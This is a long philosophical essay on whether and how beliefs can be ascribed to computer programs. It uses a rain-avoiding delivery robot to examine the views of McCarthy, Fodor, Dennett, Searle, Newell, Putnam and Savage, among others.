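The built-in ascription predicts this, because a robot that doesn't believe rain makes paths wet has no reason to stay off the path when it rains. The swapped ascription doesn't predict it. Under that ascription, the robot avoids the path because it believes that it is not raining and wants to avoid dry paths, so losing the belief that rain makes paths wet gives it no obvious reason to change its route.

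The two ascriptions are hard to tell apart from deliveries alone, but the routine's steps show why the swapped one fails. The routine compares "Avoid wet paths" with "Rain makes the path wet" and finds the symbol *wet* in both, which sets off the detour. The swapped ascription changes the meaning of *wet* in only one of these sentences, so the routine would be matching dryness with wetness.

McCarthy's definition can make some use of this evidence. His criteria already count changes in a machine's internal state as well as its outputs, and his table of beliefs covers every state the machine could be in, which arguably includes the states a repairer could produce by deleting a sentence. He was also sympathetic to looking inside the machine. In a note on behavioural definitions, he imagined a behaviourist trying to understand a computer. The behaviourist would fail if he tried to define each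 of its qualities by its behaviour. He would have to suppose all at once that it had a memory, an arithmetic unit and a control structure, and then test the predictions that followed.

But none of McCarthy's criteria requires the ascribed beliefs to correspond to separate items in the machine. He could not require this in general, because he wanted to ascribe beliefs to thermostats. He thought a thermostat could believe that the room is too cold without understanding the concept "too cold", since the structure of that sentence belongs to our language and not to the thermostat. On Fodor's theory, a thermostat with no inner sentences has no beliefs.

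McCarthy could adopt a more limited criterion that applies only to machines that store sentences. Of two ascriptions that otherwise do equally well, we would prefer the one whose beliefs match the sentences that produce the behaviour. The designer can be wrong about which sentences those are, so the criterion doesn't simply guarantee the answer the designer wants.

### The chess program and its queen

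Dennett objected to Fodor's theory with an example. He had heard a chess program's designer complain that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because opponents could expect to chase the program's queen around the board. But nothing in the program meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". Dennett thought the tendency emerged from the program's other calculations, and he expected much of what we call belief in people to be similar.

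For example, suppose a chess program gives a position one point for every square its pieces can reach. At the start of a game its queen can't reach any, but in the middle of an empty board it can reach 27. Moves that bring the queen out will therefore tend to score well, even though the programmer never wrote a rule about queens.

Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* (1987). His theory requires a machine to explicitly represent whatever its computations work on, but not the rules that govern those computations. A chess program, for example, must represent the actual and possible positions on the board. A rule may be stored, but it can also result from how the program or the hardware works. On Fodor's theory, the machine has the thought that a rule expresses only if consulting the rule is one of the steps it goes through. He assumed that the program in Dennett's example didn't consult a rule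 about getting its queen out early, so on his theory it never had the thought that it should.

A program has to apply some rules without first looking them up. In an 1895 dialogue, Lewis Carroll imagined a tortoise who accepts "p" and "if p then q" but will not accept "q" until someone writes down a further premise saying that q follows from them. Once he has that premise, he asks for another saying that q follows from all three, and so on without end. Similarly, a program that had to look up every rule before applying it would never draw a conclusion.

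McCarthy's distinction between believing a law of logic and merely using it is of the same kind. McCarthy thought that to believe the rule that takes us from these premises to "q", a program would need a language with sentences about sentences, and some principle connecting its statements about a sentence with the sentence itself. For example, the delivery robot uses a rule of inference when it combines its sentences about rain and wet paths. If it believed the rule, it could also work out that learning the weather would tell it which route to take, and so decide to ask.

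McCarthy's complaint that Dennett credited chess programs with too many general beliefs supports Fodor. McCarthy blamed many of the programs' weaknesses on their lack of such beliefs. To believe that Black has a backward pawn, a program would need rules for deriving that statement in the right positions and for using it to decide which moves to examine. The program that counts squares has no such rules for its tendency to bring out the queen early. A program that stored a sentence recommending the move could store another making an exception for opponents who are good at trapping early queens. To make the same exception in the program that counts squares, a programmer would have to change the scoring, which would also affect how it moved its knights and bishops.

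So the designer's remark predicts the program's moves well but is of little help in repairing it. Fodor's reply shows only that the example is compatible with his account of how thinking works. Dennett can still say that people use the word "belief" for tendencies of this kind, and the reply doesn't show that they are wrong to.

Dennett's objection is harder to answer for beliefs that nobody has thought of. Most people believe that zebras don't wear overcoats in the wild (another of his examples), though probably few of them had a sentence about it in their heads. A common answer is that people also believe whatever follows obviously from their stored sentences. The delivery robot would then believe "The path is wet", although it never stores that sentence. But this brings back the question of what counts as obvious, which McCarthy had not settled either.

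### The same knowledge in different sentences

The computer scientist Allen Newell objected to treating the stored sentences as the knowledge itself. In "The Knowledge Level" (1982), he argued that we can describe a computer at several levels, such as its circuits or its program, and added another that covers only its goals, its possible actions and what it knows. At this level, we predict its behaviour by the principle that an agent will select an action if it knows the action will lead to one of its goals. Newell defined knowledge as whatever we can ascribe to the agent so that this principle predicts its behaviour. He placed the program's symbols at the level below, where they make the knowledge available for use. *The Mode of Computing* (2019) also places meaning at the knowledge level, and describes the machine as transforming strings of symbols without awareness of what they mean.

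Suppose two robots have to deliver a hundred numbered parcels. The first stores one sentence, "Parcels 1 to 100 go to the east building, except number 7, which goes to the west building." The second stores a hundred sentences, one for each parcel. At Newell's knowledge level, they know the same things and make the same deliveries. But if beliefs are stored sentences, the robots start with no beliefs about the parcels in common.

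A defender of Fodor's theory can answer that the difference matters when something goes wrong. If the memory holding the first robot's sentence fails, it no longer knows where to take any of the parcels. A similar fault in the second robot's memory might affect only one parcel. Newell could accept this, since he expected knowledge-level descriptions to be incomplete and left such failures to be explained at the symbol level.

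Newell's objection counts against saying that a program believes exactly the sentences in its memory, but it doesn't support the kind of rival that worried McCarthy. The two robots' sentences agree about where every parcel goes, so an observer who ascribed one robot's sentences to the other would be wrong about how it stores its information, but not about parcels. A rival like the swapped ascription, however, gives the robot a different view of the weather. Newell's principle doesn't rule that out, because it tests knowledge and goals together, and a change in one can make up for a change in the other.

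### Rain, snow and the shape of a symbol

So far we have read the robot's stored sentences as if they were in English. Fodor's theory requires the inner sentence to *mean* p, and Stich used another screen to show that we cannot tell what a sentence means from its shape. Otto, who speaks German, has a screen in his head that shows "It's raining" whenever it starts to snow. He opens his umbrella when it shows "It's snowing". The screen also contains "Rain is white", and Otto expresses the belief that goes with "It's raining" by saying "Es schneit" ("It's snowing"). So when the screen shows "It's raining", Otto clearly believes that it is snowing.

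If any pairing of shapes with meanings is allowed, the shape "rain" in Otto's inner code could mean snow, but it could just as well mean sleet or the dark of night. Some function will pair any inner state with any sentence we choose, which is what Stich meant by "functions are cheap". The theory therefore has to explain what makes one pairing correct.

One answer is that the pairing should preserve internal role. Otto's "It's raining" is connected to perception, other beliefs and action in much the way that "It's snowing" would be in an English speaker who had such a screen, so it means that it is snowing. McCarthy put forward a similar hypothesis about thought, in which a person or machine holds its information in a huge network. A thought is a node whose meaning depends on its links to other nodes, whose meanings depend on their own links. To communicate a thought completely, one would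 have to send everything reachable from that node, which would normally be the being's entire experience. He concluded that translating a thought into a public language is always approximate. This is a difficulty for any theory that bases meaning on internal role, because no two believers have quite the same network and someone has to decide how much similarity is enough.

### Chess or war

Fodor raised a more serious objection to this answer in "Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother" (1978), using an example suggested by the philosopher Georges Rey. One computer simulates the Six Day War and another simulates a game of chess. As Rapaport (2015) recounts in *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, the two machines could go through internal states that are "identical, step by step". Their symbols would then have the same internal roles, even though one machine's symbols are about armies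 and the other's are about chess pieces.

Dennett (1991), in *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science*, identified the target of Fodor's paper as AI in general and, in particular, "procedural semantics", the theory that an expression's meaning is the procedure a computer carries out with it. Fodor objected that translating a program into machine instructions shows what the machine will do with the symbols, but not what they refer to outside the machine.

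Some real programs have more than one use. Rapaport mentions a method for analysing X-ray diffraction data that, with a few modifications, also solves Sudoku puzzles. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) describes a chess program that could also control a strip of coloured lights in an art installation, with a lamp for each square of the board and a colour for each value of piece.

Some alternative readings of a program's symbols fail. Rapaport discusses a program, taken from the philosopher Michael Rescorla, that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Given the numerals 115 and 20, it returns 5, which is correct in ordinary notation. If we read the numerals in base 13, they stand for 187 and 26, whose greatest common divisor is 1, so the program's answer is wrong. The relations between symbols therefore rule out some interpretations, as they ruled out the swapped ascription.

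Looking inside the program rules out rival interpretations that ignore its structure, but not one that copies the structure exactly. Suppose we read *rain* as dry weather and *wet* as dry wherever they occur. The delivery robot's sentences become "The weather is dry", "Dry weather makes the path dry" and "Avoid dry paths". The routine still finds the same symbol in the rule and the goal, the inference is as good as before, and deleting the rule still explains the change of route.

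According to *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025), Fodor held that there is "no computation without representation", and that thinking is computation over symbols that represent things. His point was that the form of a computer's symbols determines what the computer does with them, but not what they represent. Smith likewise argued that we should analyse what a program's symbols stand for separately from the behaviour they produce, and only then ask how the two are related.

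### Connecting the symbols to the world

Fodor's solution was to look at what causes the symbols. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, he held that concepts get their content from their informational relations to the environment rather than from their roles in thinking. Brook and Stainton (1997), in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, say that on this view content is nothing more than causal or lawful relations between the world and words or brain states.

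The causal link between the weather and the robot's sentences answers the careful version of the swapped ascription. Rain causes the robot's sensor to add the sentence we read as "It is raining", and dry weather does not, so the symbol *rain* is about rain wherever it occurs in the program. A chess computer connected to a camera above a board would have symbols about chess pieces, even if another machine in the same inner states was tracking tanks.

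But if a symbol means whatever causes it, the robot can never be wrong. When a lawn sprinkler wets the sensor, the sprinkler causes the symbol too, so the symbol must mean "rain or sprinkler" and the robot is still right. Fodor's answer was that some causes depend on others. Someone may think "horse" on seeing a cow on a dark night. Cows wouldn't have this effect if horses didn't, but horses would still make people think "horse" even if cows never did. So the thought is about horses, and the person looking at the cow is mistaken.

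The robot's sensor doesn't pass this test. Rain and sprinklers both set it off by wetting it, and neither effect depends on the other. Both depend on the signal the sensor sends down a wire, so Fodor's test would make the sentence mean something like "There is a signal on the wire". That is hardly what the designer intended, and it would not help a repairer who wanted to know whether the robot was wrong about the weather. If a camera or a weather forecast could also produce the sentence, there would be a better case for saying the sentence was about rain, because rain is what these signals usually have in common.

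Looking inside the program, as the original idea proposed, is also no longer enough to tell what it believes. If a technician copied the robot's program, unchanged, into a machine whose sensor responds to dry weather, the same sentences would be about something else. Anyone who wants to know what the program believes has to inspect the sensor as well as the memory, though this may be no trouble for a repairer.

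Stich drew a more radical conclusion about people. He thought that the ordinary notion of belief classifies inner sentences by what they mean, but that a mature science of the mind would have no use for beliefs classified this way. If the brain responds only to the form of its sentences, as Fodor's theory requires, then what they refer to seems to add nothing to an explanation of what the brain does next. Fodor replied that a science can state its laws in one vocabulary and describe the mechanisms behind them in another, so psychological laws can mention what people believe even though the mechanisms are computational.

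A causal theory must also explain symbols that no sensor produces. Nothing in the world causes a program to store "not" or "if" in the way that rain causes the robot to store its sentence, so the meaning of these words probably does depend on how the program reasons with them. "Paris is the capital of France" is harder to explain, because the robot has never been to Paris and does not reason about it. The only causal link between the sentence and the city is the designer who typed it in.

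## The view that the designer's intention gives the sentences their meaning

No sensor produces the delivery robot's sentence about Paris and no routine reads it, but the designer knew what he meant when he typed it. Perhaps his intention is enough to give the sentence a meaning. A note on a kitchen table with the words "Back at six" is about a particular person and a particular evening because of what its writer had in mind.

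Philosophers call this aboutness *intentionality*. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, give the example "Napoleon was exiled to Elba". Many philosophers think these ink marks are about Napoleon only because people who have beliefs about him use them to communicate. On this view, the sentence has derived intentionality, while the people's beliefs have original intentionality. The same applies to an encyclopedia stored on a computer that answers typed questions. A naive user may think he is talking to another person, but the answers still get their meaning from the people who made and use the system. Even a chess computer has the goal of winning only because people gave it that goal. Dennett and Haugeland find this line of thought persuasive but call it "not really an argument".

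If programs are like encyclopedias, the built-in sentences mean what the designer meant by them. Someone who reads *rain* as dry weather has misread the sentence, just as an English speaker misreads the German word *Gift*, which means poison, if they take it to mean a present.

Whether the program believes the sentences is a further question. One could hold that it does, because the designer set out to build a machine with those beliefs and gave it sentences meant to express them. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, held that running a program never gives a machine beliefs, and that any meaning its symbols seem to have belongs to people.

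### The man in the room

Searle was attacking "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things. His main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Most people asked whether he ate it will answer no, although the story doesn't mention it. Schank's program could do the same because it had general information about restaurants.

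Searle imagined doing the program's job by hand. He is locked in a room and knows no Chinese. People give him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and handing certain symbols back. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and call what he hands back answers, but he doesn't know this. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of the stories. Since the computer has nothing that he lacks, Searle concluded that it doesn't understand them either.

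A common reply was that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system but still not understand Chinese.

Others suggested putting the computer in a robot with a camera and arms. This is close to Fodor's idea that symbols get their meaning from what causes them. Searle replied by imagining himself inside the robot, and we can imagine him inside the delivery robot too. When rain wets the sensor, a card with a squiggle drops into his compartment. He looks up the squiggle in his rules and presses a button, which steers the robot to the covered walkway. He could do this for years without learning that it had anything to do with rain or parcels.

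Searle's answer about memorising is weaker here, because the man cannot memorise a rain sensor or a set of wheels. The robot has parts that he doesn't, so his ignorance does not prove that the robot has no beliefs about rain. But the example still shows that someone can follow the rules perfectly without knowing what the symbols are about.

Searle concluded that any meaning a computer's symbols seem to have comes only from how its programmers and users think of them. This limits the designer's authority, because users' interpretations also count and may differ from the designer's, as the greenhouse owner's did about the robot's sensor. Searle also thought that programmers could treat what goes into and out of his stomach as information if they wanted to. If a willing interpreter is enough to give symbols meaning, the designer's reading is only one of many. Someone who thinks it is the correct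 one needs a further reason, such as that the designer made the machine for a purpose and chose the symbols to serve it.

### The thermostat on the wall

Searle quoted McCarthy's remark that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. He asked his readers to take it seriously and consider whether the "hunk of metal on the wall" could have beliefs that might be strong or weak, anxious or secure, dogmatic or rational. He thought it was not a candidate. In his view, the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that ascribes beliefs to a thermostat is false. He also wanted to know what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers, and he argued that such a theory couldn't explain this.

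If Searle is right, a thermostat has no beliefs. McCarthy's definition allows a set of beliefs to be ascribed to it, so the definition does not test for belief. Making the criteria stricter until only one ascription remained for each program would not help, since that ascription would still be to a machine with no beliefs.

But Searle said openly that he was asserting this, not arguing for it. McCarthy, by contrast, thought we should ascribe beliefs to a machine when doing so helps to express what we know about it, which it doesn't for every machine. For example, we understand a light switch no better if we credit it with a belief that we want the light on.

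Searle also required the difference between things with minds and things without them to be intrinsic to those things. Otherwise, he said, anyone could treat people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds. McCarthy could reply that requiring ascriptions to be useful already prevents this, because ascribing beliefs to a hurricane doesn't help us predict where it will go.

Searle thought brains have causal powers that produce intentionality, much as other biological processes produce milk. He didn't think only brains could have beliefs, and he considered it an empirical question whether other materials could have the same powers. But he did not say what the powers are, so a designer who accepted his view would have no way to check a robot for them.

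### Meaning from natural selection

Dennett answered that human meaning is derived too. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, he imagined a man who plans to hibernate in a capsule so that he can see the twenty-fifth century. Since the man can't foresee every danger, he builds the capsule into a robot that can find energy, avoid threats and negotiate with other robots. The robot may make plans that its maker never thought of. But if artifacts have only derived intentionality, those plans are about things only because its maker wanted to survive.

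Dennett then argued that people are in the same position as the robot. He borrowed the biologist Richard Dawkins's description of organisms as survival machines for their genes. If the robot's intentionality is derived from its maker's purposes, ours is derived from natural selection, which designed us but has no purposes.

When McCarthy read the paper in 1986, he told Dennett that it got to the root of their disagreement with Searle. McCarthy had never heard the phrase "derived intentionality" and asked who had coined it.

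If Dennett is right, a belief can get its meaning from outside and still be a real belief. Even if the designer gave the robot's sentences their meaning, that would then be no reason to deny that the robot believes them. Searle could answer that natural selection, unlike a designer who has thoughts about rain, has no thoughts to pass on. On his view, evolution explains why brains exist, but brains produce intentionality, just as evolution explains why cows exist, but cows produce milk.

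Dennett's view also has the odd consequence that the robot's meanings may be better documented than ours, because we can ask its designer what he meant by *rain* but can't ask natural selection whether a frog's eye is for detecting flies or dark objects. But the designer's answer can't be more definite than his own thoughts. If he never considered sprinklers, and we ask whether he meant "rain" or "water falling from above", he will have to decide, because he has no earlier answer to remember.

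### Replacing the names

Designers can also be wrong about what they have built, especially if they have given its parts impressive names. The computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised his colleagues for this in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). The blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces his complaint that a researcher who calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND begs the question and may mislead a lot of people, "most prominently himself". McDermott advised the researcher to call it G0034 and see whether he could still convince anyone that it did part of what understanding involves.

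He gave similar advice about stored facts. Some programs represented the idea that happiness is a state of mind by linking two items, HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND. If the programmer renames the second item G1073, the program will run as before, but the claim that it knows something about happiness will seem much more doubtful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Truly Part of You* (Read the Sequences), suggests replacing all the suggestive English names.

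We can use this advice to test how much of a sentence's meaning the program itself supports. Suppose the designer gives the delivery robot to an engineer who has never met him, after replacing the important words in its memory:

- It is G1-ing.
- G1 makes the path G2.
- Avoid G2 paths.
- G3 is the G4 of G5.

The engineer can work out by watching the sensor that G1 has something to do with water. She can tell from the routine that G2 is a condition of paths that G1 causes and the robot avoids. This could be wetness or slipperiness, because the robot has no sensor for the state of the path. She learns nothing about G3, G4 and G5, so the last sentence could be about Paris and France, or about a captain and his ship.

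"Slippery" is a much better alternative to "wet" than the swapped ascription was. It gives the symbol the same meaning in both sentences, it fits what the sensor responds to, and deleting the rule has the same effect on either reading, so the designer's intention is the only reason to prefer "wet".

The test can also reveal mistakes that the designer misses because the words are familiar. Suppose he mistypes "wet" as "west", so the rule reads "Rain makes the path west". When he checks the listing, he may still read the word as "wet". The engineer sees "G1 makes the path G6" and "Avoid G2 paths", notices that the symbols don't match, and correctly predicts that the robot will take the open path in the rain. The designer meant the robot to believe that rain makes the path wet, but his intention doesn't make the routine work.

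Renaming is harmless only if the program uses its symbols only internally. A customer who receives a slip with the words "Delayed by rain" learns the reason for the delay, which he couldn't learn from "Delayed by G1". He reads *rain* as an ordinary English word, and the designer can't change what it means to him by privately deciding that it means something else. So the test is too strict for a program that exchanges sentences with people, since their shared language also helps give its words meaning.

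### Whose description is it?

Clancey (1989), in *The Frame of Reference Problem in Cognitive Modeling*, discussed a similar confusion about whole descriptions. An observer notices a pattern in a robot's behavior, describes it in his own terms, and then assumes that this description exists inside the robot and produces the pattern. Clancey therefore asked whether the representations belong to the robot, the designer or the observer.

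One of his examples was AARON, a program by the artist Harold Cohen that drew people standing in a garden. AARON produced each line by comparing the current state of the drawing with its goal state, and it followed simple two-dimensional constraints such as "find enough space". It didn't plan the details in advance or keep a "mental photograph" of the drawing. The depth that someone sees in the drawing was part of the viewer's description.

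A designer can make this mistake about his own machine. If he watches the delivery robot on a rainy day, he may say it believes that the covered walkway is drier than the open path. This predicts the robot's route, but the robot has no sentence comparing the two paths, so he would have nothing to edit if he wanted to correct the belief. The robot takes the walkway because the routine sends it there when its search succeeds.

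Clancey also doubted that a designer can permanently fix the meaning of his symbols. The designer may later interpret his own notation differently. Other people's interpretations can also affect what the program does if it asks them questions while it runs. For example, if the delivery robot asked a porter whether the path was wet, one porter might say yes whenever it was damp and another only when there were puddles. The robot would then take different routes in the same weather, whatever the designer had meant by *wet*.

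### A circuit that stores no sentences

Designers can sometimes prove that a machine's states mean what they are supposed to mean. In *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties*, Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986) defined a machine's knowledge by how its state correlates with its environment, so a machine can know something without storing a formula for it. They called this approach *situated automata*. Brafman and Tennenholtz later used the same notion of knowledge.

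Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1990), in *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems*, apply this to each location in a machine's memory. They write w(a, t) for the value of location a at time t in a possible history of the world, w. The information in a value v is then

M<sub>a</sub>(v) = {(w, t) | w(a, t) = v},

which is the set of all histories and times at which the location has that value. The location carries the information that p if p is true at every one of them.

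The overview *Rosenschein and Kaelbling* gives an example about the weather. The designer states that it is raining whenever an input bit is on, that the ground is wet whenever it is raining, and that wet ground stays wet until the sun comes out. He also states that he wants an output bit, when on, to mean that the ground is wet. A compiler then works out a circuit in which the output bit is on only if the ground is wet.

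Suppose there is also an input that is on whenever the sun is out. One rule that works is

next output = (rain or current output) and not sun.

We can prove by induction that the output is never wrong. At first the output is off, which means only that the machine has no information about the ground, so it can't be wrong. Suppose the output is not wrong at some moment. It will be on at the next moment only if the sun is not out and either it is raining or the output is already on. In both cases the ground is wet now, and without sun it will still be wet at the next moment. So the output won't be wrong then either.

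This machine stores one bit and no sentences. The designer's statements about rain and sun are in the specification, which the compiler finishes processing before the machine starts. A single value can also carry many facts. In Rosenschein and Kaelbling's report, one location stores a minimum age for a man called Fred. If its value is 18 and everyone 18 or over can vote, it carries the information that Fred can vote, although nothing in the machine is about voting.

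A designer can have an intended ascription for a machine with no built-in sentences and support it with a proof. The proof rules out the reading "The ground is dry". But if wet ground is always slippery, the proof shows that the output carries the information that the ground is slippery as well as the information that it is wet. The designer still has to choose which of these facts the output is meant to represent.

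The proof also depends on what the designer assumes. If a lawn sprinkler can turn on the rain input, his first statement is false and the proof fails. The input then carries only the information that there is rain or a sprinkler, so the designer, not the machine, has the false belief. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986) showed in *What Can Machines Know?* that the properties of this kind of knowledge depend crucially on such assumptions about the system. Clancey objected that the specification still reflects the designer's way of describing the world. In his view, compiling it into a circuit makes the machine faster but doesn't make the description more objective.

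### Where the designer's word counts

The designer's intention is most useful when the rest of the evidence is evenly balanced. For example, it gives us a reason to interpret the symbol *wet* as meaning "wet" rather than "slippery", so anyone who later adds a moisture sensor for the path will know to connect it to that symbol.

The designer's intention can also help a repairer decide which part of a machine is faulty. Suppose a flag called BATTERY-LOW sends the robot to its charger, but someone has connected it to the thermometer by mistake, so the flag comes on in hot weather. Its cause suggests that it means "It is hot", while its effect suggests that it means "The battery is low". If the designer meant the flag to be about the battery, the repairer should move the wire and leave the charging routine alone.

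But suppose the flag is connected to the thermometer and turns on a fan. The designer copied the code from an older robot and still thinks the flag is about the battery. If we took his word, we would say that on hot days the robot falsely believes its battery is low, and we would expect it to go to the charger. Instead it cools itself down. The flag works as a sign of heat, and the designer is wrong about what the robot believes.

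McCarthy could add the designer's intention to his criteria, since the designer is part of the world W, but only as a tie-breaker. If it outweighed the other criteria, the definition would always pick out the sentences the designer intended, and the designer could no longer use it to check his work.

The designer's intention may well settle that the stored sentence is about Paris and not Lyon, but it doesn't make the sentence a belief. The designer could write "Paris is the capital of France" on the robot's lid and mean the same thing by it, and nobody would say that the robot believed it. For the stored sentence to be a belief, the robot must be able to use it, and the designer can bring that about only by changing the robot.

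## Do behaviour, rationality and simplicity single out one set of beliefs?

The designer's intention is useful as a tie-breaker only if several sets of beliefs fit the program equally well. McCarthy expected almost no such ties in a complex program, while Quine, Davidson and Dennett thought some were unavoidable. Part of this disagreement is a mathematical question about how much an observer can work out from a machine's behaviour, the assumption that it acts rationally, and a preference for simple explanations.

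### Experiments on a sealed box

In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward F. Moore studied what an experimenter can learn about a machine with a finite number of states without opening it. McCarthy listed the paper among the references for his 1979 essay. At each step the experimenter reads the machine's output and chooses an input, and the machine moves to its next state. He can use as many copies of the machine as he likes, but every experiment must end after a finite number of steps.

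Moore proved that no such experiment can distinguish the machine from every other machine. Suppose the experimenter's longest run lasts 1,000 steps. Another machine could use a counter to behave exactly like the first for 1,000 steps and then do something different, so it would give the same results. A longer experiment could detect this machine, but not one that counts higher.

Similarly, someone who has watched the delivery robot make 1,000 deliveries can't rule out that it believes wet paths are safe after the thousandth delivery. This ascription explains every route so far, so it meets McCarthy's criterion that beliefs should account for behaviour as well as the ordinary one does, though it is less economical. But it gives little support to the view that two ascriptions can be equally correct. The two make different predictions about the next rainy day, so one of them is wrong and the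 observer doesn't know which.

Moore also proved a more encouraging result about machines that can get from any state to any other. Among all the machines that no experiment could distinguish from such a machine, exactly one has the fewest states, ignoring what the states are called. We find it by merging any two states that would never lead to different outputs. An experimenter who knows the maximum number of states in advance can identify this smallest machine with a finite experiment.

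Behaviour and simplicity together can single out one machine, but it may not be the one the designer built. Merging states removes the difference between a robot that stores an idle sentence about Paris and one that stores an idle sentence about Berlin. It also removes more useful sentences, such as the rule that rain makes the path wet. A second delivery robot could store no sentences and have its rain sensor wired directly to its steering. As long as nobody edits the first robot's memory, the two robots take the same routes in the same weather, so they have the same smallest equivalent machine. That machine needs only two states to handle the weather, wet and dry, and nothing in it corresponds to the rule about rain.

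### Trading beliefs against goals

Even if we knew what an agent would do in every situation, we would still have to decide how much of its behaviour to explain by its beliefs and how much by its goals. Suppose a man takes his umbrella to work. We could explain this in either of the following ways. The middle columns show how much he values each outcome.

| Chance of rain, in his view | Carry it, rain | Carry it, dry | Leave it, rain | Leave it, dry | Expected value of carrying | Expected value of leaving |
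|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| 20% | 20 | 3.75 | 0 | 6.25 | 7 | 5 |

On the first reading, the expected value of carrying the umbrella is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 6 = 7. On the second, the man thinks rain much less likely but cares much more about what happens if it comes. The expected value is again 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 3.75 = 7.

We can do this with any probabilities. Write P(s) for the original probability of a state of the world s, and U(a, s) for the original value of doing a in that state. Choose any other probabilities Q(s), as long as none of them is zero, and change the values to

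V(a, s) = U(a, s) × P(s) / Q(s).

To get an action's new expected value, we multiply V(a, s) by Q(s), so Q(s) cancels and leaves U(a, s) × P(s), as before. Every action keeps its expected value, including actions nobody has yet offered the man. We could even say he is 99% sure of rain, provided we also said he cares 99 times as much, relative to before, about what happens on dry days.

The two readings still predict the same choice when the man gets new evidence. Suppose he hears a forecast of rain, and such forecasts are right 80% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, his probability of rain rises from 50% to 80% on the first reading and from 20% to 50% on the second. The expected values of carrying and leaving become 7.6 and 2 on the first reading, and 11.875 and 3.125 on the second. Both values on the second reading are 1.5625 times those on the first, so he makes the same choice on either reading.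 The two readings therefore do equally well on two of McCarthy's criteria, that beliefs should change reasonably and that the machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals.

Economists usually prevent this trade by requiring that an outcome have the same value in every state of the world. To use this requirement, we need an outcome that can occur both in rain and in dry weather, such as winning £10. Suppose the man has no preference between winning £10 if it rains and winning £10 if it stays dry. If £10 is worth the same to him either way, he must think rain 50% likely. To defend the 20% reading, we would have to say that £10 is worth four times as much to him in the rain, which the requirement rules out.

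The statistician Leonard Savage used this idea in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He proved that if someone's preferences satisfy certain axioms, we can represent them as maximising expected value with exactly one set of probabilities, provided that values don't vary with the state. Under one of his axioms, P4, someone who would rather bet on rain than on dry weather for a prize of £10 would also rather bet on rain for a prize of £1,000. Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, show that a theory in which values may vary with the state amounts to Savage's axioms without P4. *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, by Karni and Schmeidler, also lets values vary with the state. The probabilities are then no longer unique, so Karni and Schmeidler give a separate economic reason for selecting one set as the person's own.

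The proviso that values don't vary is an assumption that preferences alone can't confirm. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane made this point in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) with an example about currencies. Here is a simpler one of the same kind. A dollar will be worth 100 yen if a law fails and 200 yen if it passes, and a trader is equally happy to win a dollar if it fails or a dollar if it passes. She must then be equally happy to win 100 yen if it fails or 200 yen if it passes. If a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases, she thinks the law is equally likely to fail or pass. If a yen is worth the same to her in both cases, the same choices imply that she thinks the law is twice as likely to fail as to pass.

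The assumption is sometimes false. For example, hot soup is worth more on a cold day. We could avoid the problem by treating "soup on a cold day" as a separate outcome, but that outcome can't occur on a hot day, so we could no longer use it to compare the probabilities of hot and cold weather.

McCarthy's criteria include no requirement of this kind. They allow an observer to say that the delivery robot cares more about its parcels when it rains. Simplicity counts slightly against this, since "Parcels matter more in the rain" is a more complicated goal than "Parcels matter". But a machine's designer may have deliberately given it such a goal.

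### Changing what the words refer to

Savage's observer offers bets on rain and assumes that the agent understands "rain" as he does. With a program, we also want to find out what its words refer to.

Putnam, in *Models and Reality* (1980), used results from mathematical logic to argue that we can't fix what our words refer to just by making our sentences true. The simplest argument of this kind uses a *permutation*, which swaps things with one another. Suppose we swap the car and the airport in the airport program. The word *car* now refers to the airport, and *airport* refers to the car. We also reinterpret *at* as a new relation, at*, which holds between two things if the ordinary relation holds after we undo the swap. The program stores the sentence *at(car, home)*, which now means that the airport is at* home. By the definition of at*, this is true if and only if the car is at home.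 So the sentence keeps its truth value, although *car* now refers to the airport.

The same method works for any permutation π. If a name referred to x, it now refers to π(x), and if a predicate applied to x, it now applies to π(x). A simple sentence is then true on the new reading exactly when it was true on the old one. Words like "not", "and" and "every" preserve this, so longer sentences keep their truth values too.

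The new reading satisfies all of McCarthy's criteria as well as the old one does. The beliefs are as consistent and as numerous as before, they change at the same times, and the same conclusions follow from them. The goal *want(at(I, airport))* now concerns the car, but the program still achieves it exactly when the man reaches the airport, so no behaviour could favour either reading.

Patrick Hayes, a computer scientist who had written with McCarthy, met a related problem when he tried to write everyday knowledge as logical axioms. *The Naive Physics Manifesto* (1979) discusses the unintended models of such axioms, which are structures that satisfy the axioms but that their author didn't have in mind. For example, if the only axioms about "above" are that nothing is above itself and that the relation is transitive, they are also true of "later than". Hayes wanted a high ratio of facts to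 concepts, to rule out simple unintended models. The cryptogram argument depends on much the same ratio. But adding axioms can never exclude a permuted reading, because such a reading makes true every axiom that the original reading makes true.

Like reading parcels as stages of parcels, a permuted reading would not hinder a repairer, because he would find the same false beliefs in the same places. If we identify a belief with the set of situations in which it is true, as Brafman and Tennenholtz do, the permuted and unpermuted readings even ascribe the same beliefs.

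A more damaging version of Putnam's argument starts from the fact that any consistent set of sentences is true of some structure. If that structure has as many members as there are things in the world, we can pair each member with a thing and interpret the sentences so that they are true of the world. The robot's mistaken sentence "Parcel 7 is in the east building" would then be true, and the repairer would have no false belief to look for.

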